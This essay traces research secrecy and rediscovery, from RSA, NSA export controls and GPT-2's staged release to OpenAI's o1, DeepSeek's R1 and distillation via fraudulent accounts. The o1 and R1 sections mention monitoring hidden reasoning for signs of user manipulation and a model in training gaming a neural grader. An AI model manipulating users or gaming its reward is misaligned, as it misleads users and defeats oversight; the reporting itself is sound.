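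The history of RSA fits this account. For three years after Cocks wrote his note, nobody outside the intelligence agencies found the method. Diffie and Hellman then published the idea of a public-key system without a full working example, and the MIT team had one five months later. In their paper, which Rivest (2026) reproduces in *On the growth of cryptography*, the team wrote that Diffie and Hellman's article "motivated our research". Rivest and Shamir kept proposing methods, and Adleman broke most of them. Few people would keep trying through such failures if they thought no method existed.

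But the news that a solution existed was not enough inside GCHQ, where Ellis's proof had been available since 1970 and some colleagues still thought the idea crazy. Cocks thinks it helped that his mentor stated the problem mathematically and that he himself didn't know how many people had already failed to solve it. Singh writes that Cocks and Williamson each needed less than an hour once they understood the question. So a good description of the problem can help a rival nearly as much as the news that it has an answer.

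### Pressure, review and export rules

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, reads foreign governments' messages and protects those of the United States. Reading foreign messages becomes harder if good codes spread abroad. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, and "now it was out in the open".

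In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, who turned out to be an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on encryption. He warned that articles on encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules on exporting weapons. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls that the penalty for breaking the rules was something like five years in jail. Stanford's lawyer told him that applying them to research was, in the lawyer's opinion, unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle the matter.

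The conference went ahead. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), professors presented some of their graduate students' papers, so that the universities would back them legally. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

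The agency did act officially against George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor who had invented an encryption device. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that the NSA imposed a secrecy order on his patent application. The government lifted the order in 1978 after the university protested.

Inman also wanted a law on cryptographic research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The bill was "dead on arrival" according to the NSA history, as cited in a Stanford Magazine account that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). Hellman later recalled warning that a law would backfire even if the courts upheld it, because angry academics would give a hundred talks about a result before submitting it for publication.

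In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, which included academics, then recommended that researchers and journals voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that a committee advising the National Science Foundation called the proposal a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's purpose. A later law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the system had failed. Breit's committee had made a similar arrangement work for fission in 1940, but that was during a war, and the physicists feared what Germany might build. Cryptographers had no comparable fear, and many believed that banks and ordinary people needed better codes.

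The remaining controls were export rules, which listed cryptography as a munition along with tanks and missiles. American companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and many shipped weaker versions instead. The rules were hardest to enforce for software. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread beyond the United States. Federal prosecutors investigated him for years without bringing charges. The rules also let exporters freely mail a program abroad in a printed book, even when they could not lawfully send it as a file. Activists mocked this distinction by printing encryption code on T-shirts.

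The government eased its export rules in stages. In 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. By the late 1990s online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign firms were selling it, and the government was losing in court. In January 2000 it dropped most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption. The rules had never kept the idea of public keys secret, because it had been in print since 1976. They did restrict the products that American firms sold abroad, which may have made the NSA's work easier for some years.

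### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that the code was a munition and that he would need an export licence to publish it internationally. Bernstein sued in 1995. He argued that he was expressing ideas to other cryptographers, and that the government could not make him ask permission first.

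A federal district judge agreed with him in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, did too in May 1999, by two votes to one. The panel objected that officials could refuse a licence at their discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. It stressed that its ruling was narrow, protecting source code as cryptographers use it but not holding that all software is speech.

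This decision has less authority than its fame suggests because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and no higher court ever ruled. A related Sixth Circuit decision, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), still stands. A law professor brought that case over encryption programs for his course, and the court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also said that courts must consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

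### The export rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to AI models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, to most countries. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a better model was already publicly available.

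On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement, but the guidance it issued that day was about chips, not weights. Four months later, Mark and Scher, in their legal study, found no federal agency with the authority to restrict the publication of open weights.

The encryption rules had tried to stop people from publishing work they wanted to share. The weights rule would have been easier to enforce and to defend in court, because it covered files that companies already wanted to keep from their rivals. But one strong open-weight model, from any country, would have freed every weaker closed model from control, much as one French laboratory had ended the silence on fission in 1939.

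### Algorithms, weights and free speech

A law that classified AI research would go much further than an export rule, because it could forbid a scientist to publish her own work even within the United States. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, so a court would probably first ask whether the work is speech.

Mark and Scher think that the algorithms for training and running models are probably protected speech. People write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, and a programmer can read them much as Bernstein's colleagues could read Snuffle. Academic research has the strongest claim to protection. A company's research would probably be protected too, though perhaps less strongly.

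Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what someone else thinks, and engineers do not discuss them one by one. They see weights as instructions to a machine and compare them to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the Ninth Circuit did not protect in *Bernstein*. They also compare weights to a skyscraper. Its plans carry ideas from architects to builders, but this doesn't give the building itself constitutional protection.

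The comparison with object code is reasonable, but *Bernstein* gives it only weak support, because the panel ruled on source code and did not decide whether object code can ever be speech. A developer might also argue that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which is a way of communicating. A language model also produces text, unlike a lift shaft. Mark and Scher acknowledge this last objection. They expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help as the users' own speech, and they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection for AI in general.

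Courts have accepted many limits on software even when they treated it as speech, because they cared about what the software did. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a judge in Arizona upheld an engineer's indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software. More recently, courts upheld restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns. A limit on releasing dangerous weights could therefore survive even if courts treated weights as speech.

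### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order that forbids someone to publish, rather than a penalty after publication. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher expect them to treat the classification of AI research the same way. Classifying a paper is not enough to stop a newspaper or website that already has it from publishing it. The government has to ask a court for an order, as it did in 1971, when *The New York Times* obtained a classified history of the Vietnam War known as the Pentagon Papers.

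The government lost that case. Mark and Scher take their test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, under which publication can be blocked only if it is sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. A general appeal to national security does not meet that test. The only judge to have blocked publication of a born-secret idea, in the *Progressive* case, could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher note that there has been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint for a speculative risk, even of extinction.

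The government would find it especially hard to show that publishing an algorithmic insight meets this test. The insight does no damage until somebody uses it to train a model and that model, or a person using the model, does something terrible. A judge may well doubt that such harm is direct or immediate. It would be much easier to restrain publication of working instructions for a biological weapon. The government's case would therefore be weakest against general research, which is what someone worried about loss of control would most want to withhold.

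Prosecuting people after they disclose a secret avoids the rule against prior restraint, but it does not make the information secret again. A trial may also force the government to confirm the secret or reveal more of it, so agencies often discipline leakers quietly instead. When prosecutors do go to court, they prefer to use the Espionage Act, even for nuclear secrets.

Licensing, under which the government would approve a model before its developer released it, as it approves drugs and aircraft, might do better. Courts call this an administrative prior restraint and allow it if the scheme sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, gives applicants access to a court and makes the government justify each refusal. The encryption rules failed in *Bernstein* because they lacked such safeguards. If a court thought the safety tests singled out speech for its content, the government would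 also have to show that the tests were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups to settle disputes peacefully, without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher read recent Supreme Court decisions as preventing a president from setting up a classification scheme for AI research by decree. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their powers. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense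 Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict access.

Congress would also have to let the agency move quickly. An important new rule normally goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. That can add up to seven or eight months, not counting drafting. In the earlier example of twenty teams, an outsider would on average have found the secret by then. Mark and Scher recommend exempting AI rules from much of this procedure. Existing exemptions for military matters and emergencies might already apply.

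Even a fast agency could silence only the people whom American law can reach. Suppose twelve of the twenty teams are American and obey the law. The other eight remain free to publish what they find, and at the same rate the first of them will succeed after 15 months on average, so the law would have caused a delay of nine months. The delay might be somewhat longer if the foreign teams had been relying on American papers, and shorter if they could tell from the sudden silence where to look.

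## GPT-2 and MIRI: AI researchers who withheld their own work

In the late 2010s, no law required AI researchers to keep their work secret, and most routinely published their papers and code. Two organisations broke with this custom. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its research to itself. In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, described a language model called GPT-2 but withheld its weights. Outsiders had a copy of GPT-2 online after about six months. It is much harder to tell what MIRI's secrecy achieved.

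### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a few lines of text fairly coherently for a page or more, though a good result often took several tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misuses that worried its staff, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI released a much smaller model, a paper and the code for generating text, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

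Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research to trace how this decision came about. A senior OpenAI employee told him that colleagues trying out the model in 2018 compared it to "deep fakes for text" and were unsure how worried to be. Some urged the employee not to release it before the American elections that November. That winter, the employee used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while sitting in an airport, and was startled by how good it had become. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned generating realistic long articles as a possible use of a similar design, so OpenAI expected others to have similar models soon.

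OpenAI's staff also wanted to set a precedent. They were not confident that GPT-2 was dangerous, but they expected later models to be, and they wanted researchers to start thinking about what to publish before the question became urgent. Withholding the model could therefore have been worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that some outsiders could reproduce the model.

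In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release". It would publish a family of models from the smallest to the largest, leaving time after each to see what people did with it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the four:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
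| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Cornell was one of four universities and research centres that studied the full model before its release, after agreeing not to pass it on. This was an early, very small-scale version of the vetted access that developers now use for far more capable models.

### The replications

The first serious rival, Grover, appeared in late May. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had spent less than two months training it. Grover was similar to GPT-2 but built specifically to write fake news. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers needed them to build detectors. His team published the training code but at first held back the largest model. When researchers emailed him, Zellers looked up their names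 on Google and then sent them the model.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had never used this kind of model before. He spent about 200 hours of his vacation on the project, using about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him for free. He estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80 per cent of what he needed, and said the mystery around GPT-2 had made the project more enticing.

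OpenAI's head of policy talked to Leahy about Russian disinformation but did not quite change his mind. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, then argued that GPT-2 would do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need time to make truly dangerous systems safe, and a custom of waiting would help them take that time. This convinced Leahy at once, and he kept his model private. The model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought, though Zellers believed that more data and another month of work would have fixed it.

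Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a full-sized copy of GPT-2 online on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. *OpenGPT-2* estimated the cost of training it at about 50,000 dollars and stressed that the students had no experience with language models. But according to Shevlane, they had used 500,000 dollars' worth of free computing to train ten versions, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under 10,000 dollars. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer. The Grover team also released its largest model that month, reasoning that others were already available.

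All these projects ran on Google's computers. Shevlane found that Google had a commercial reason to be generous, since it wanted to show how easily its chips could train large models. Its competitor Nvidia published code that made such training easy on Nvidia chips. Firms that sell computing power may therefore help other people build a model that a laboratory wants to delay.

Even so, many who could have ended the delay chose not to. By August, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia withheld the weights of its own, larger model, and the start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule. Shevlane calls staged release a partial success that gained about four to seven months. He thinks companies cooperated more readily than universities because managers can block a release and worry about bad publicity.

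The delay could not have been permanent, because training kept getting cheaper. Willison reproduces a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in January 2026 spent about three hours and 73 dollars training a model that outscored GPT-2. Karpathy put the original cost at about 43,000 dollars, so the price had fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. At that pace, anyone with 1,000 dollars could have trained an equivalent model after just over four years, even if nobody had released a copy.

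### Evidence of misuse

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* mentions discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no known cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible. They trained the model further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI's staff were more willing to publish because the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the next largest model's.

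OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and nine months is a short time to look for one. The lack of known misuse might also mean that the delay worked. But the Brown copy had been online for more than two months by then with no reported harm, which suggests that the original fears were exaggerated, at least for a model of this quality.

### What other researchers thought

Many researchers saw the announcement as a publicity stunt. Shevlane points out that a claim to have built something dangerously new is also a claim to scientific credit, and academics already felt that company laboratories got too much of it. AI also progresses in small steps, and one researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 beat the previous record on a standard test by only 0.8 points, "So it's dangerous now." Others resented that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. EFF, an American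 online civil liberties group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but thought it had handled the release badly.

Some researchers objected to the idea that scientists should control what others do with their work. A senior researcher at a large company told Shevlane that knowledge is good for the world in the end, and another researcher said that stopping misuse was a job for policymakers. Shevlane replies that a trained model is a tool as well as knowledge. Even its makers understand little of what the numbers inside it mean, but anyone who downloads them can use the model.

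The most practical complaint was about access. Zellers's colleagues had asked OpenAI for GPT-2 and learned that they could only query a demonstration version, so they built their own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get it. Shevlane directly links these refusals to the replications that undermined staged release. The limit might have lasted longer if OpenAI had given more researchers access.

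But that would have required better security than AI developers then had. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives a later example. In 2022, the company Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### MIRI's closed research

MIRI, Shlegeris's employer, had gone much further than OpenAI. It studies how to ensure that AI systems smarter than people do what their makers intend. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was withholding the ideas themselves, whereas OpenAI had described its methods and withheld a model.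 MIRI mainly feared that people would lose control of AI, so it kept its ideas from respectable laboratories as well as from criminals.

Soares's first reason was that an insight into how to control AI might also help people make it more capable. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, which makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. Soares thought MIRI should spread findings like that as widely as possible. Probability theory, however, eventually helped researchers discover machine learning, though knowing it isn't enough to build a program that recognises cats. He thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, and preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time.

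Soares also thought secrecy would make the research go faster. MIRI's staff had noticed they were avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. Soares compared MIRI's current work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. He conceded that the policy would make it harder to work with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems.

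The argument from speed would justify keeping rough notes private even if they contained nothing dangerous. The argument from danger depends on how AI develops. Soares wrote that it would matter less if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence work on capabilities. Those methods have progressed rapidly since 2018, so this now looks like the more relevant case.

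Two years later Soares reported that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had sought a new basis for controllable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks by gradual adjustment. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes him as unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The institute published some other work that year, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but warned that its public research was not representative of all its work.

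Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's new policy partly because it would generate data about the consequences. Outsiders have had very little of that data. To judge whether the secrecy helped, they would need to know what MIRI found, whether another laboratory could have used it to build more capable systems, and whether critics could have spotted the flaws earlier by reading the work. The project's failure doesn't settle either of the last two questions. Research that fails to make AI controllable may still contain a way to make it more powerful, though it is equally possible that MIRI had nothing worth hiding.

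### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a more general way to decide whether publishing a result will increase misuse. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Moderately skilled attackers therefore gain the most, since the most skilled could discover the result themselves and the least skilled could not use it. Publishing code or weights along with the idea also helps less skilled or poorer attackers.

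Defenders, too, gain only if they lacked the knowledge and can apply it. But they also need an effective defence to exist and to be cheap enough to spread.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 criminals could exploit a flaw in a program, and 60 of them would find it without help. Publication informs the other 40 but also prompts a repair that protects 90 per cent of computers. If damage is proportional to the number of informed criminals times the share of unprotected targets, publication reduces it from 60 units to 10. Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 would have worked out an AI method for imitating voices, and that publishing it leads to precautions that protect 20 per cent of people. Publication then raises the damage from 10 units to 80.

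Software flaws often resemble the first example. Programmers can usually write a repair within weeks. The repair removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws on their own.

AI methods often exploit ordinary social habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can send out an update that changes this. A program that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade it, and a company would have to monitor ordinary calls to use it. Defenders may also not need the publication, since some, such as Facebook, employ many AI researchers who could discover a relevant method themselves.

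Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed terms and arguments from software security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software maker before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that such delays often last only about a month. Salesforce's chief scientist defended releasing CTRL by saying that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse, as they do in information security. Shevlane and Dafoe think these comparisons make openness look safer than it is. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant share of cases, but they leave out the wider benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

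### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of openness reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. A propagandist could write fake articles by hand before GPT-2, and by September 2019 he could download a similar model from someone else. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released the 355-million-parameter model, noting that many others could already train one as good. An employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models also contributed to the final release.

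This argument is convincing once an equivalent model is online, since withholding another copy then protects almost nobody. It is weaker as a general policy, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each release a model 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, each adds only a little danger, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the one they started from.

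People also use the argument before an equivalent exists, on the grounds that somebody will publish one soon. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this consideration. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise everyone can use everyone else as an excuse. That is a sensible way to choose a common rule, but it is less persuasive to a researcher who has no influence over the others and expects them to publish next month whatever she does.

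### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even when almost everyone favours it. Suppose 20 teams have the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing it. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent. With five teams it would be 23 per cent, and with fifty it would be 92 per cent. For the overall risk with 20 teams to fall to 5 per cent, each team's chance of publishing would have to be about 1 in 390. Unlike the rediscovery formula for cryptography, this calculation assumes that every team already has the result.

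Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Shevlane cites it in explaining why GPT-2 was hard to contain. Even if no team is reckless or malicious and all 20 honestly estimate the danger, some will guess too low, and the team with the lowest estimate decides for everyone. More teams make it more likely that one will be badly wrong.

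The paper argues for a "principle of conformity", under which a team that could act alone gives weight to the judgment of the others. Leahy did something like this when he kept his model private. The Brown students had emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's creators and received no answer, but they did not discuss their planned release with OpenAI's policy staff. Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other groups, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team either. However, if a field overestimates a danger, conformity will keep useful work from everyone, which may have happened with GPT-2.

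## OpenAI's reasoning models and the rivals that reproduced them

The people who copied GPT-2 in 2019 could work from OpenAI's paper and part of its code. OpenAI published much less about o1, announced in September 2024. It reported what o1 could do and named the general kind of training behind it, but kept secret the details of the method and most of the text of the model's reasoning. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched o1 on a hard mathematics test. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and explained its training method. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on answers from OpenAI's models, and Congress has since considered how to stop rivals from doing this.

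### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps may include trying one approach to a problem, finding an error and starting again. Users could get earlier models to do some of this by asking them to think step by step, but o1 did it much better and without being asked.

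OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), compares o1 with the company's existing model, GPT-4o, on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question competition for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 per cent. OpenAI also named the method, reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good attempts so that it makes similar ones more often. Two charts show that o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for this training, and as it gave the model longer to think about each question.

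Competitors could learn from the announcement that the approach worked, that the gain was large, and that more computing would increase it. In terms of the rediscovery formula from cryptography, the announcement probably raised both the number of teams searching and each team's chance of success. But OpenAI did not explain which problems it had trained on, how it decided which attempts deserved a reward, or how its algorithm worked.

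OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from customers, apart from a few published samples, and showed them a summary that the model wrote. One reason was safety, because OpenAI hoped to monitor the raw text for signs that a model was manipulating its users. That would work only if the model could write freely, so the company did not want to train it to make its reasoning fit for customers to read. OpenAI also cited "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that developers had to pay for hidden text they could not read.

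### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's model is called R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they built it from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already trained to predict text. They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples from people. The training repeated four steps:

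1. The model received a problem in mathematics, coding or logic and wrote 16 attempts at it.
2. A program checked the final answers. It compared a mathematical result with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. Attempts also earned credit for following the required format.
3. The algorithm compared each attempt with the others in its group. It subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards varied.
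4. It then adjusted the weights to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, within limits on how far the model could change at once.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn one point each, and the other 12 earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

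Nobody has to grade the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as a grader at this stage, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during 10,400 rounds of training, each with 32 problems. The January version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches without being shown how.

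R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with a bonus for keeping to one language, had the model produce many answers, and trained it further on the good ones. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless replies as well as correct ones. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, and the paper gives 79.2 per cent for o1.

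DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. The first full-sized copy of GPT-2 had taken six months, even though OpenAI had revealed more about GPT-2. A revised paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* that September after peer review. In *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Science News quoted one of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, as saying that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". Outsiders still could not tell how closely R1's training resembled o1's, but they no longer needed OpenAI's method to build a model of that quality.

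### Rediscovery or distillation

In late January 2025 OpenAI told several news organisations that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had trained its AI on responses from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid this technique, called distillation, when it is used to build a competing system. According to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT fuels debate over AI building blocks* (2025), David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of it, but OpenAI had not published any.

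The case for independent rediscovery rests mainly on the R1 paper. DeepSeek's own researchers proposed the training algorithm and published it in 2024. The reward for R1-Zero depended on whether an answer was correct and properly formatted, so this stage of training did not need another model's text. DeepSeek also could not simply have copied o1's reasoning from its replies, because OpenAI hid it.

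But the same paper contains some evidence of distillation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers from OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some knowledge indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such text in the final phase of that training. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, as TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported. An advisory from three US security agencies later dated distillation campaigns by Chinese companies to at least late 2024, before R1 came out. These accusations come from a competitor and its government, and most of them concern what DeepSeek did after R1.

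The two explanations are compatible. Reinforcement learning has to start with a model that sometimes succeeds, and text from OpenAI's models may have helped V3-Base reach that point. But Guo and colleagues credit the mathematics and code in its training data for its ability to produce plausible solutions. Text from OpenAI can't easily explain the next 62 percentage points, though, because R1-Zero gained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. So DeepSeek probably worked out an effective method for itself after OpenAI had announced that one existed, perhaps with some help from OpenAI's outputs.

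### Why selling answers gives away ability

Distillation works because each answer a company sells is a worked example of the skill it is selling. A model trained on enough of these examples also improves on new questions of the same kind. The rival's model is trained on only the successful solutions, without the thousands of failed attempts the original model may have needed in training to find each one.

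DeepSeek demonstrated this by training smaller models from other companies, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on R1's outputs. The *Brief analysis* notes that this worked better than training a small model with the same reinforcement learning. Two of the resulting models beat o1-mini, a smaller member of OpenAI's o1 family, on some mathematics and coding tasks. Any developer could download the new models or use R1 to train more.

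A chain of thought is much better training data than an answer alone, because it contains every step. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data a distiller can get. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation also led Google to stop showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models. Even when the reasoning is hidden, a rival can still, for example, have a strong model grade a weaker one's attempts. The grades can then serve as the reward for training the weaker model on tasks such as writing, where no simple program can check the answer.

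The seller cannot remove this risk without making the product worse, because the quality that attracts customers also makes the answers good training material. Checking customers' identities only partly helps, because developers can get the answers from other people. The web pages DeepSeek used for training contained OpenAI's answers because other people had posted them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

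Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, described the limits of distillation in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* on 22 April 2026 (Toner, 2026). She said it can speed up or replace some stages of building a model, chiefly by supplying training data, but cannot be used to steal a whole model. The distiller still needs a base model, computers and capable engineers.

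### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 exchanges per account:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What they were mainly after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replies on political topics that would satisfy Chinese censors |
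| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer control, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use and coordination of software tools |

A single request of this kind could look harmless. Anthropic drew its conclusions from the volume and repetition of the requests and from technical records, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

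Anthropic named the three companies with high confidence but did not publish the records outsiders would need to check its claim. It is also hard to tell from the numbers how much each company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few compared with the roughly five million attempts R1-Zero produced in its own training, but one good answer from a stronger model may be as useful as many failed attempts.

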